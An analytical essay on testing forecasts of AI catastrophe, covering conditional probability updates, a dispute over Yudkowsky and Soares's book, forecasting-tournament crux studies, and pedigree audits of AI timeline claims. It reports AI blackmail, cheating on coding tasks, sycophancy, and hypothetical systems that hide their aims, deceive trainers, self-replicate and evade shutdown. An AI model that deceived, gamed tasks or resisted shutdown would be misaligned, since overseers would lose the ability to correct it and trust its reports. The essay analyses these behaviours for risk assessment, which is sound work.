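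A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 100 percent, so tomorrow's weather can't refute a 30 percent chance of rain. The same is true of a probability of extinction, which also can't be checked against a record of past forecasts, as a weather forecaster's probabilities can. It still has some content if the person who gives it says which observations would change it, and by how much.

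### Moving a probability by a stated amount

Suppose an analyst puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. She also names an indicator, which is that before 2030 an AI system copies itself to outside computers and resists being shut down. She gives this a 30 percent chance and would raise her estimate to 35 percent if it happened. The formula used earlier for the arrival of superintelligence also applies to this indicator:

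0.20 = 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × P(catastrophe | no indicator)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20 percent today, sees a 30 percent chance that an indicator will appear by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 35 percent if it did. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 14 percent if 2030 arrives without the indicator, because (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.35) / 0.70 is about 0.14. If she would stay at 20 percent in that case, her estimate today should be 24.5 percent.

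The indicator multiplies her odds of catastrophe by about 2.2. By Bayes' rule, this means she thinks the indicator is about twice as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Other people can dispute that ratio even if they have no view on the 20 percent.

In 2030 anyone can score her 30 percent estimate, but nothing will show whether 35 percent was the right response to the indicator. The 35 percent is a commitment, and it is useful because others can hold her to it.

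The formula also limits the chance of a large change in someone's estimate. Someone at 0.1 percent has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 1 percent, and someone at 95 percent has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever falling to 50 percent. So when people with extreme estimates are asked what would change their minds, they will mostly name events they consider unlikely, and this isn't a sign of evasion.

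### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no evidence could count against the theory in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. The book argues that AI systems trained with methods like today's will have preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

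Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that also predicts something about present systems. They don't require a superintelligence that kills people as proof. They found almost no research in the chapter with the book's main argument, only a dialogue between two aliens and stories about an imaginary AI called Mink.

The book's online appendix does list bad behaviour by real systems. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones.

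Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems' friendly behavior reveals little about their goals, because developers trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone, a suspicion that would be consistent with any other kind act too.

By Bayes' rule, if bad behaviour makes a theory more likely, its absence must make the theory less likely, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose blackmail has a 10 percent chance of turning up in tests if an AI's goals are alien and a 1 percent chance if they aren't. If the odds start even, seeing blackmail raises the probability of alien goals to 91 percent, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 48 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat blackmail as strong evidence of alien goals and its absence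 as only weak evidence against them.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares need the two chances to be far apart, and the point about human drives suggests they may not be. A model trained on human writing might resort to blackmail just as often without any alien goals, in which case the blackmail would not be evidence of which kind of goals it has. The list is better evidence against the rival theory that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare it with, that it's easy to make AI systems nice.

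But the "human drives" theory is just as easy to stretch to fit the evidence. Somebody in history has done almost every bad thing, and Barnett and colleagues don't name any misbehaviour in ordinary use that would count as alien. S.K., a forum user who annotated the whole essay, suggests GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be reassuring, given what whole nations have done. A commenter on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster. This is a good reason to worry about superintelligence, but it is a different argument from the book's.

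### Endpoints and logic

Barnett and colleagues also write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. S.K. replies that no present model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

This reply succeeds because you can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. You can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess, for example, without knowing a single move. But that confidence comes from thousands of finished games, and we have no such record for superintelligence. The reply is a reason to treat today's good behaviour as weak evidence of safety, but not a reason to expect a catastrophe.

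It also postpones the test until AI systems are strong enough to gain something by resisting. That stage might resemble the middle range that Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through, where, as with Microsoft, nobody could easily shut them down but they couldn't conquer the world either. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the two sides should make different predictions about this range. Barnett and colleagues expect visible problems that developers can fix, while Yudkowsky and Soares's theory suggests that a capable system would conceal its aims until it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that AI may cross the range too quickly for anyone to learn from it, but they would then need to say how quickly, and people could check that forecast.

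Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand for data. The commenter said many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, the commenter reasoned, a superhuman AI might think of it too.

A conclusion can follow from its premises without new data, but the premises still need support. One premise in arguments about AI risk is that training gives an AI goals that only roughly match what its developers intended. Researchers can test this claim on small neural networks. The deception argument shows that deception is possible, but anyone who gives it a probability of 20 or 95 percent also needs a reason to think it is that likely.

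Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's case yields few checkable predictions about current AI systems, but wrong to treat the lack of murderous plots as a failed prediction. A theory that is hard to test may still be true, but extreme confidence in it is harder to justify.

### The same test for optimists and sceptics

Barnett and colleagues forecast that during the middle stage "we will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". Their evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This record is real, and the book's authors have none for their own forecast, but it covers only systems that couldn't resist correction.

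The forecast that developers will fix safety problems through iteration has no date and no measure. Its supporters can take good behavior in the next model as a sign that iteration worked, and bad behavior as a problem that developers have found and can now fix. They could make the forecast testable by choosing a measure, such as how often a model evades an instruction to shut down. They might predict that this rate will halve with each generation until 2029, and state how much confidence they would lose if it rose for two generations in a row.

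Claims that AI progress will soon stall often have the same defect. One sceptic in a study described below wrote that "AGI is much harder than experts think, and will take longer", which is consistent with any amount of progress short of AGI. The best openly available reasoning models have recently gained about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A sceptic who expects a stall could predict a gain of less than 5 points in 2027 and say how their view would change if the gain were 13.

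### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute asked sceptics and people concerned about AI to do this kind of work over eight weeks in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. There were 11 people in each group, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

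The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each group could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

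The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. Participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, including these:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
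| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

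Every cell is a separate median, so the rows don't obey the formula exactly.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the events by how much each group could expect to learn from them, given how likely each event was. Both groups expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, which meant alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. This is sensible if those people are good at noticing evidence, but an outsider still can't tell from it what the evidence would be. The next most informative events were lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power for the sceptics, and war and progress in alignment for the concerned group. Some popular topics, such as faster American economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems, would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group.

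### Why so little of the gap would close

The event most likely to bring the groups together was the finding about replication and shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants under the aliases Yael, who was concerned, and Blake, a sceptic:

| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
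| Risk if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and Blake gave it 15 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22 percent and reported that the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by 5.35 percent. The figures in the table average to 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6 percent. The published result seems to come from applying a percentage from a logarithmic measure to a gap in percentage points. By either calculation, answering the best question they found would be expected to close about a twentieth of the disagreement.

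Averaging with Yael's own 31.5 percent leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to push her estimate in one particular direction. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake considers the finding less likely than she does. For a finding to be a good crux, the camps must therefore disagree about how likely it is, and it must matter a lot to at least one of them.

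Such events may be rare before 2030 because much of the disagreement concerns a later period. Both groups thought AI would very likely (88 and 90 percent) outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years that included extinction and a halving of the population.

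### A question that has come true

The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent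 checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

A panel makes the formal decision, but the condition appears to have been met more than three years early. The sceptics had given it a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, so the sceptics' forecast was better, although participants spent only about ten minutes on the question.

Williams asks in a subtitle whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". By the answers participants gave in 2023, it isn't. The sceptics' median would be 0.12 percent with such a result and 0.10 percent without it, and the concerned group's median would be slightly lower with it. A participant who is now alarmed would have to explain what they hadn't considered. One possible explanation is that the result came early, since they had to answer for any date up to 2030.

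Most of the other questions, including the one about replication and shutdown, have deadlines in 2030.

### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. Each interviewee started with the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100, then named an event with at least a 10 percent chance that would change this estimate. They could also name further events that would matter if the first one had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, estimated how each outcome would change their view.

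McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. They scored each question by how much a forecaster would learn from its answer, as a share of what the forecaster would learn from being told whether the catastrophe happens.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
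| AI systems take away basic rights from part of a population (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Best question from the forecasting sites | 0.28% |

These questions can be concrete. The condition in the one about rights would be met if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

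This is good evidence that people often forecast things that have little bearing on the risk. It is weaker evidence about which events matter most, because eight people made quick judgements about very small probabilities. Even the best question leaves almost 94 percent of the uncertainty unresolved. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (August 2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with forecasts of the catastrophe given each answer.

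### Revised forecasts and moved goalposts

Forecasters revise a forecast when they change the number but keep the question the same. AI 2027 did this when it changed its median dates for a fixed milestone and published the reasons. Forecasters move the goalposts if they instead change the question, or what counts as an answer to it, so that the number can stay the same.

One concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered their estimate on the same question from 60 to 30 percent, partly because the public and political leaders had begun to take AI risk seriously. Others can check this reason, and it implies that the participant should raise the estimate again if that attention fades.

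In an essay, Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of always declaring their theories compatible with new evidence, either by reinterpreting old claims or because those claims were vague from the start. But the essay doesn't compare any earlier prediction with a later one, so a reader can't tell which of these happened, if either did.

Rolling deadlines are easy to miss. Suppose someone says in 2026 that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2036, and thinks the risk is spread evenly over the decade. If nothing has happened by 2031, the chance for the remaining five years should be about 5 percent. Someone who instead says "10 percent within the next decade" every year never has to lower the number. That can be consistent, but each statement is a new claim about a different ten years.

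These cases are easier to tell apart if people state in advance what would change their minds. The statement should give the event, the deadline, the chance of the event, the new estimate for either outcome, and who decides whether the event has happened. Someone needs to decide because people interpret the same words differently. One sceptic in the 2023 study noted that an AI might have the three abilities in the replication question only in "a very weak" form. A concerned participant may picture an AI that breaks into secure computing centres, while a sceptic pictures one that starts extra copies of itself on its developer's own machines. Either could later say sincerely that what happened wasn't what they had meant.

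People may also have good reasons not to change their estimates as they said they would. The analyst who promised to go from 20 to 35 percent might go only to 25 if researchers made a breakthrough in alignment in the meantime. She should then be able to say how far the breakthrough alone would have lowered her estimate. If she finds a new reason to stay near 20 percent after every surprise, her estimate didn't depend on the conditions she stated. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether their forecasters update as they said they would once questions start to resolve in 2030.

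## A full audit, worked on two claims

McCaslin and colleagues can wait until 2030 to see whether their forecasters keep their word, but most people who read a number about AI have to judge it the same day. Environmental scientists have long had this problem, because governments ask them for figures on emissions or toxic waste before anyone has good measurements. Two of the tools they developed, a notation for a single number and a set of rules for auditing a model, also work on claims about AI.

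### A number with its history attached

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published the NUSAP notation in 1990, naming it after the five parts it gives to every number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the numeral is 12 and the unit is hours of skilled human work, on tasks that the AI completes half the time. The spread is 5.3 to 66 hours. The assessment is an expert's view of how far to trust the figure, and Cotra doesn't take this one literally. The pedigree describes how METR produced the number, using a suite with few long tasks and many guessed human completion times.

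Ordinary error bars cover only the spread. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, links the spread to inexactness, the assessment to unreliability and the pedigree to ignorance in its guidance on NUSAP. A number can rate well on one and poorly on another. For example, the average of many simulation runs can have a tiny error bar and a poor pedigree.

Pedigree gets a score from 0 to 4 on several criteria. This is a common version of the scale:

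| Score | Proxy: is it the right quantity? | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The quantity itself | Many direct measurements | Best practice in an established field | Independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | A good measure of it | A few direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated with it | Calculated from other data | Acceptable, but experts disagree about it | Data that aren't independent |
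| 1 | Weakly correlated with it | Educated guess | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak, indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Speculation | No visible method | None |

Dividing the total by 16 gives a strength between 0 and 1. The scores are judgements, so several people should grade separately and compare their results. Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) developed a related system whose grades run from statistically valid estimates down to informed guesses, with rules for carrying the grades through a calculation.

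*Towards a Synthesis*, a short 2003 introduction to NUSAP, pairs these grades with a "diagnostic diagram". One axis shows how strongly each input affects the result, and the other shows how weak its pedigree is. An auditor should start with the inputs that are both influential and weak.

### Rules for auditing a model

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, published seven rules for "sensitivity auditing" with colleagues in 2013. An auditor first asks whether the mathematics is there to explain something or merely to impress people. The auditor then looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is. Modellers should find their fragile assumptions before critics do, and publish enough for others to repeat the work. They should also choose the right calculation, which is harder than doing it correctly. The consultant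 who modelled bird deaths at Altamont Pass as coin tosses broke that rule.

The last rule is to vary all the uncertain inputs together. The possible values of three inputs can be drawn as a cube, with the modeller's best guess at the centre. Changing one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills only 52 percent of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent figure is 0.25 percent. The corners that this method misses are the cases where several guesses are wrong at once.

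Together with the questions about definitions, track record and disconfirming evidence, these tools make a procedure:

1. Find the original claim, and note what people changed when they repeated it.
2. Define the variables, including the event, the unit, the period and any conditions.
3. Locate the guessed inputs and grade their pedigree.
4. Vary those inputs, together as well as singly.
5. Check the record of the person, model or method.
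6. Name the evidence that would show the claim to be wrong.
7. Restate the claim at the precision it has earned.

The order saves work. There is little point in varying the inputs to a quantity that nobody has defined.

### Two to three days

The first claim to audit is the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement of November 30, 2026, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland published the estimate the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The estimate assumes that research continues during the pause, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

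Amodei was describing how far the pause sets Anthropic back in a race, and Lifland was describing how much it delays the arrival of something dangerous, so their claims don't contradict each other. By Lifland's figures, each day of postponed training delays the danger by between one and two hours.

"Dangerous capabilities" is the least defined part of the claim, and the length of the delay depends heavily on which milestone the term refers to. Elsewhere in the post, Lifland reports that if companies waited 14 days before using each new model for research, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's takeoff model with superintelligence as the milestone and got 37 days for the same wait. The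 2 to 3 days could also mean a delay for Anthropic or for the world. If a rival gets there first, the pause doesn't postpone the world's first dangerous system.

Six weeks would shrink to a few days because researchers go on finding better algorithms while a pretraining run is postponed, and the run can use them when it starts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the inputs to AI development as computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and human and automated labour. Postponing one pretraining run holds up only the first. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such stored-up progress an overhang, and expect a company to catch up quickly once a limit on pretraining ends. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further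 training to turn them into superhuman researchers.

The estimate therefore depends on quantities of very uneven quality. These are suggested pedigree scores for four of them:

| Quantity | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in computing power | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.69 |
| How much AI speeds up research now | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Share of progress that needs new pretraining | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
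| Effective compute at which AI automates coding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

"Effective compute" combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Nobody has observed the amount that would automate coding, and Lifland and colleagues set it by extrapolating from time horizons, revenue or uplift.

This weakest input may matter less here than it does for a forecast date. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters in February, and changing one of them could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But Lifland's figure is the difference between two runs of the model, one with the pause and one without, so a parameter that moves both dates by 21 years could leave it almost unchanged.

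The share of progress that needs new pretraining doesn't cancel out in this way. Ivanov's estimate that open models progressed at 35 to 75 percent of the usual pace at a fixed perplexity gives a rough idea of it. At his central figure of 52 percent, six weeks without new pretraining would cost a company 48 percent of six weeks' progress, or 20 days. How much of this remains depends on how well the company catches up:

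| Share of lost progress recovered later | 25% of progress needs new pretraining | 48% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| Half | 5 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| 90 percent | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |

This is far cruder than the AI Futures Model, but it shows that for the delay to be 2 to 3 days, the company must recover about nine tenths of what it lost. That is plausible if better algorithms are the main source of progress and the delayed run can use all of them. If the company recovers only half, the delay is more like a week or two.

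METR's simpler model has eight parameters and offers another check. In it, research speed is proportional to

(1 / (1 − f))^α

where *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and α measures how much extra labour helps. Suppose *f* is 50 percent when the pause begins. At the midpoints of METR's assumptions, six weeks of normal progress would raise it to 52.6 percent. A company stuck with the older AI would do research about 1.1 percent more slowly, and if the gap lasted six months, it would lose 2 days. Taking α and the speed of automation to the ends of METR's ranges gives anything from 0.6 to 6.5 days.

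The six months is a guess and the answer is proportional to it, so the match with Lifland's figure isn't confirmation. The calculation also leaves out time spent waiting for the new model. METR's inputs are "basically educated guesses" too, from about 15 hours of work. The write-up gives the median date for automating 99 percent of AI research as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, and its author puts little weight on the exact date.

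The AI Futures Model recently did poorly on a closely related question, giving less than a 4 percent chance to the speedup that METR's November report implied. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but couldn't reach strong conclusions, and the estimate of the pause came three weeks later. The group had introduced the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because the new model assumed a smaller speedup from AI before that point. If METR is right, the new model lowered that speedup too much.

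We can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic hadn't paused, so no observation can confirm an estimate of 2 days over one of 5. The estimate does imply that the pause will have no visible effect. The best open reasoning models have recently gained 13 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At that pace, six weeks of progress is 1.5 points and 2.5 days is less than 0.1. A lasting shortfall of a point or more in Anthropic's models would count against the estimate, though it could have other causes. Evidence that research slowed during the pause would also count against it. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish audited figures for how they use their computing power, which would help settle whether the estimate is right.

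Evidence of a slowdown may already exist. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment. A figure for the pretraining delay alone leaves out this reduction in human labour on frontier work.

Lifland's 2 to 3 days are two nearby values for the middle of a distribution, which may have a much longer tail on one side. They could be mistaken for an uncertainty range, which Lifland doesn't give. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the pause delays danger by 2 days and a 20 percent chance that it delays it by the full 42. The median is 2 days and the mean is 10. Lifland warns of high uncertainty and wide distributions for the 60-to-90-day waiting period, and the 2-to-3-day estimate needs the same warning.

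The number also doesn't show whether the pause was worthwhile. Amodei said the pause was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the six weeks prevent a theft, their value depends little on how many days they add to the timeline.

A fair restatement would be: "If Anthropic's other research continues, postponing this one training run will probably delay dangerous capabilities by days, or possibly a few weeks." This still supports Lifland's argument that a short pretraining pause does much less than it appears to.

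### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei made a much larger claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that "powerful AI" could compress the progress human biologists would otherwise make in biology and medicine over 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. By powerful AI he meant, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The 5 to 10 years start only once such AI exists, and people leave out that condition when they say that AI will deliver a century of medicine in a decade.

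A year of biological progress has no standard unit. Amodei mostly thinks in terms of major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and he thinks there is perhaps one a year. You could also count new drugs, or measure how fast death rates fall. AI might multiply the number of discoveries by ten but barely change the death rate for years.

His examples give different answers. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and thinks a reduction of 95 percent or more is possible. But a century at 2 percent a year gives a reduction of 87 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 148 years. Fitting that into a decade requires a 15-fold speedup rather than a tenfold one. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Much of that gain came from saving children, and doctors can't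 repeat it by keeping 80-year-olds alive.

The claim also compares progress with AI to what biologists would have achieved without it, and after a few years of widespread AI use nobody will be able to tell what that baseline would have been.

Amodei presents the factor of ten as a guess, and his argument for it is that talent is the bottleneck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took some 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. More good scientists might have seen this sooner. He rejects a factor of 100 because experiments take time and often depend on the results of earlier ones. These arguments support a large but limited speedup, and ten is a round number that fits. His ranges, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, allow any factor from 5 (50 years in 10) to 20 (100 years in 5).

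On the pedigree scale used for Lifland's estimate, the factor of ten might score 1 each for proxy, empirical basis and method, and 0 for validation. That would give it a strength of 0.19, the same as the weakest input in the other audit.

Trials are the most important thing to vary. Suppose AI makes discoveries ten times as fast from the first day, and every treatment then needs a fixed number of years of testing in people. Only discoveries made early enough reach patients within the period:

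| Years of testing | Years' worth of new treatments delivered in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 90 |

If discovery goes only five times as fast, all these figures halve. Treatments already in trials at the start would add to them. The claim holds fairly well if testing takes a year or two, but it doesn't hold for patients if testing takes seven.

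Amodei anticipated this objection. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect any benefit. When a drug plainly works, researchers can tell sooner, and in 2020 companies took the first COVID-19 vaccines from design to authorisation in under a year. This is a good reply for infections and some cancers, but it is weaker for treatments meant to slow ageing, where the result that matters takes decades to appear, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a blood test.

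The history of drug research is a reason to be cautious about claims of this type. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, scientists became much faster at sequencing genes and screening molecules, but speeding up these steps, even a thousandfold, didn't speed up the whole process.

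The evidence since 2024 is mixed. AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected, which makes the part of the claim about raw scientific ability look stronger. But mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, needed about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for lung scarring. The results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients appeared in June 2025, more than four years later. American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024. Ten times that rate would be 500 a year, and approvals haven't come near that number.

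None of this refutes Amodei, because nobody has established that the period his prediction covers has begun. To make the claim testable, he could name the date on which powerful AI arrived and pick a measure. For cancer, a century of progress in ten years means death rates falling by about 18 percent a year. If they were still falling by only 2 percent a year five years after the start, that would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for cancer. An earlier sign would be the share of drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials, which has long been about 30 percent. If AI understands biology much better than people do, that share should rise well before death rates start falling faster.

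A justified version of the claim would be something like "If AI comes to match the best scientists in most fields, biological discovery could become several times faster, and patients would benefit some years later." That would still be one of the best things ever to happen to medicine. This version omits the factor of ten because nobody has measured a tenfold speedup.

### Modelling a risk before the data arrive

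Neither of these numbers came from a procedure designed to show its own uncertainty. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose one for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
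3. Estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that bear on the estimates.
5. Ask experts how much each quantity would change for an AI with given scores.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of total damage.

The expert estimates come from the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the question and answers privately, then sees the others' answers, discusses the reasons, and privately answers again. The organisers average the second answers. Experts give a most likely value and an interval for every quantity, so nobody has to claim more precision than they have.

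In an invented example, twenty criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack has four stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so one attempt in 16 succeeds. Each successful attack does $2 million of damage, so the expected total is 20 × 10 × 0.0625 × $2 million, or $25 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each stage by ten percentage points, to 60 percent, the total roughly doubles to $52 million.

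Suppose the experts are unsure whether AI would leave each stage at 50 percent or raise it to 70. If every stage is at 70 percent, the total is $96 million. If the computer draws each stage separately, with even odds, it will reach that total in about one run in 16. If all four stages depend on one unknown, such as how well the AI writes software, it should reach that total in about half the runs. The simulation needs to include that connection, or the worst case will look eight times rarer than it is.

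Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are scarce, which makes these models hard to validate, and most of their testing concerns cyberattacks. They are less convincing when they write that intervals and simulation let them make overall claims "with high confidence". Simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through the arithmetic but can't reduce it. Their better argument is that predictions can be compared with outcomes. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly damage stays the same, everyone can see that something is wrong with the model.

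The paper also gives one figure with more digits than its source supports. Murray and colleagues convert the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 aircraft years. They divide a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, which is correct only for an aircraft that never lands. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours. "Roughly 100,000 years of continuous flight" is as precise as the limit justifies. The inputs for AI are much weaker, so the bands another group has proposed, each spanning about an order of magnitude, may suit the evidence better than dollar amounts.

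### A panel of language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive. A three-round Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after reading anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, typically takes three to four months. An American assessment of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts on a Delphi panel with language models. They gave copies of a model different professional personas and the same evidence, and had each produce an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another copy acted as mediator and summarised the arguments for the next round.

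The quantities that matter in a risk model usually have no known true value, so Lorenz and Fritz started with quantities whose true values are known. They took three sets of published results showing how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it in a single round. With two leading models, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. The typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

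The highest correlations slightly overstate how well the method works. On one benchmark, BountyBench, some types of task are much easier than others, and guessing the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. *Within* a type, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The panels' success also depended mostly on knowing which AI they were rating. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation was slightly negative when the researchers hid the agents' names and above 0.9 when they revealed them. A good estimator should use such evidence, but a new model that nobody has written about would have no reputation for the panel to draw on, and new models are the ones whose risks people most want to estimate.

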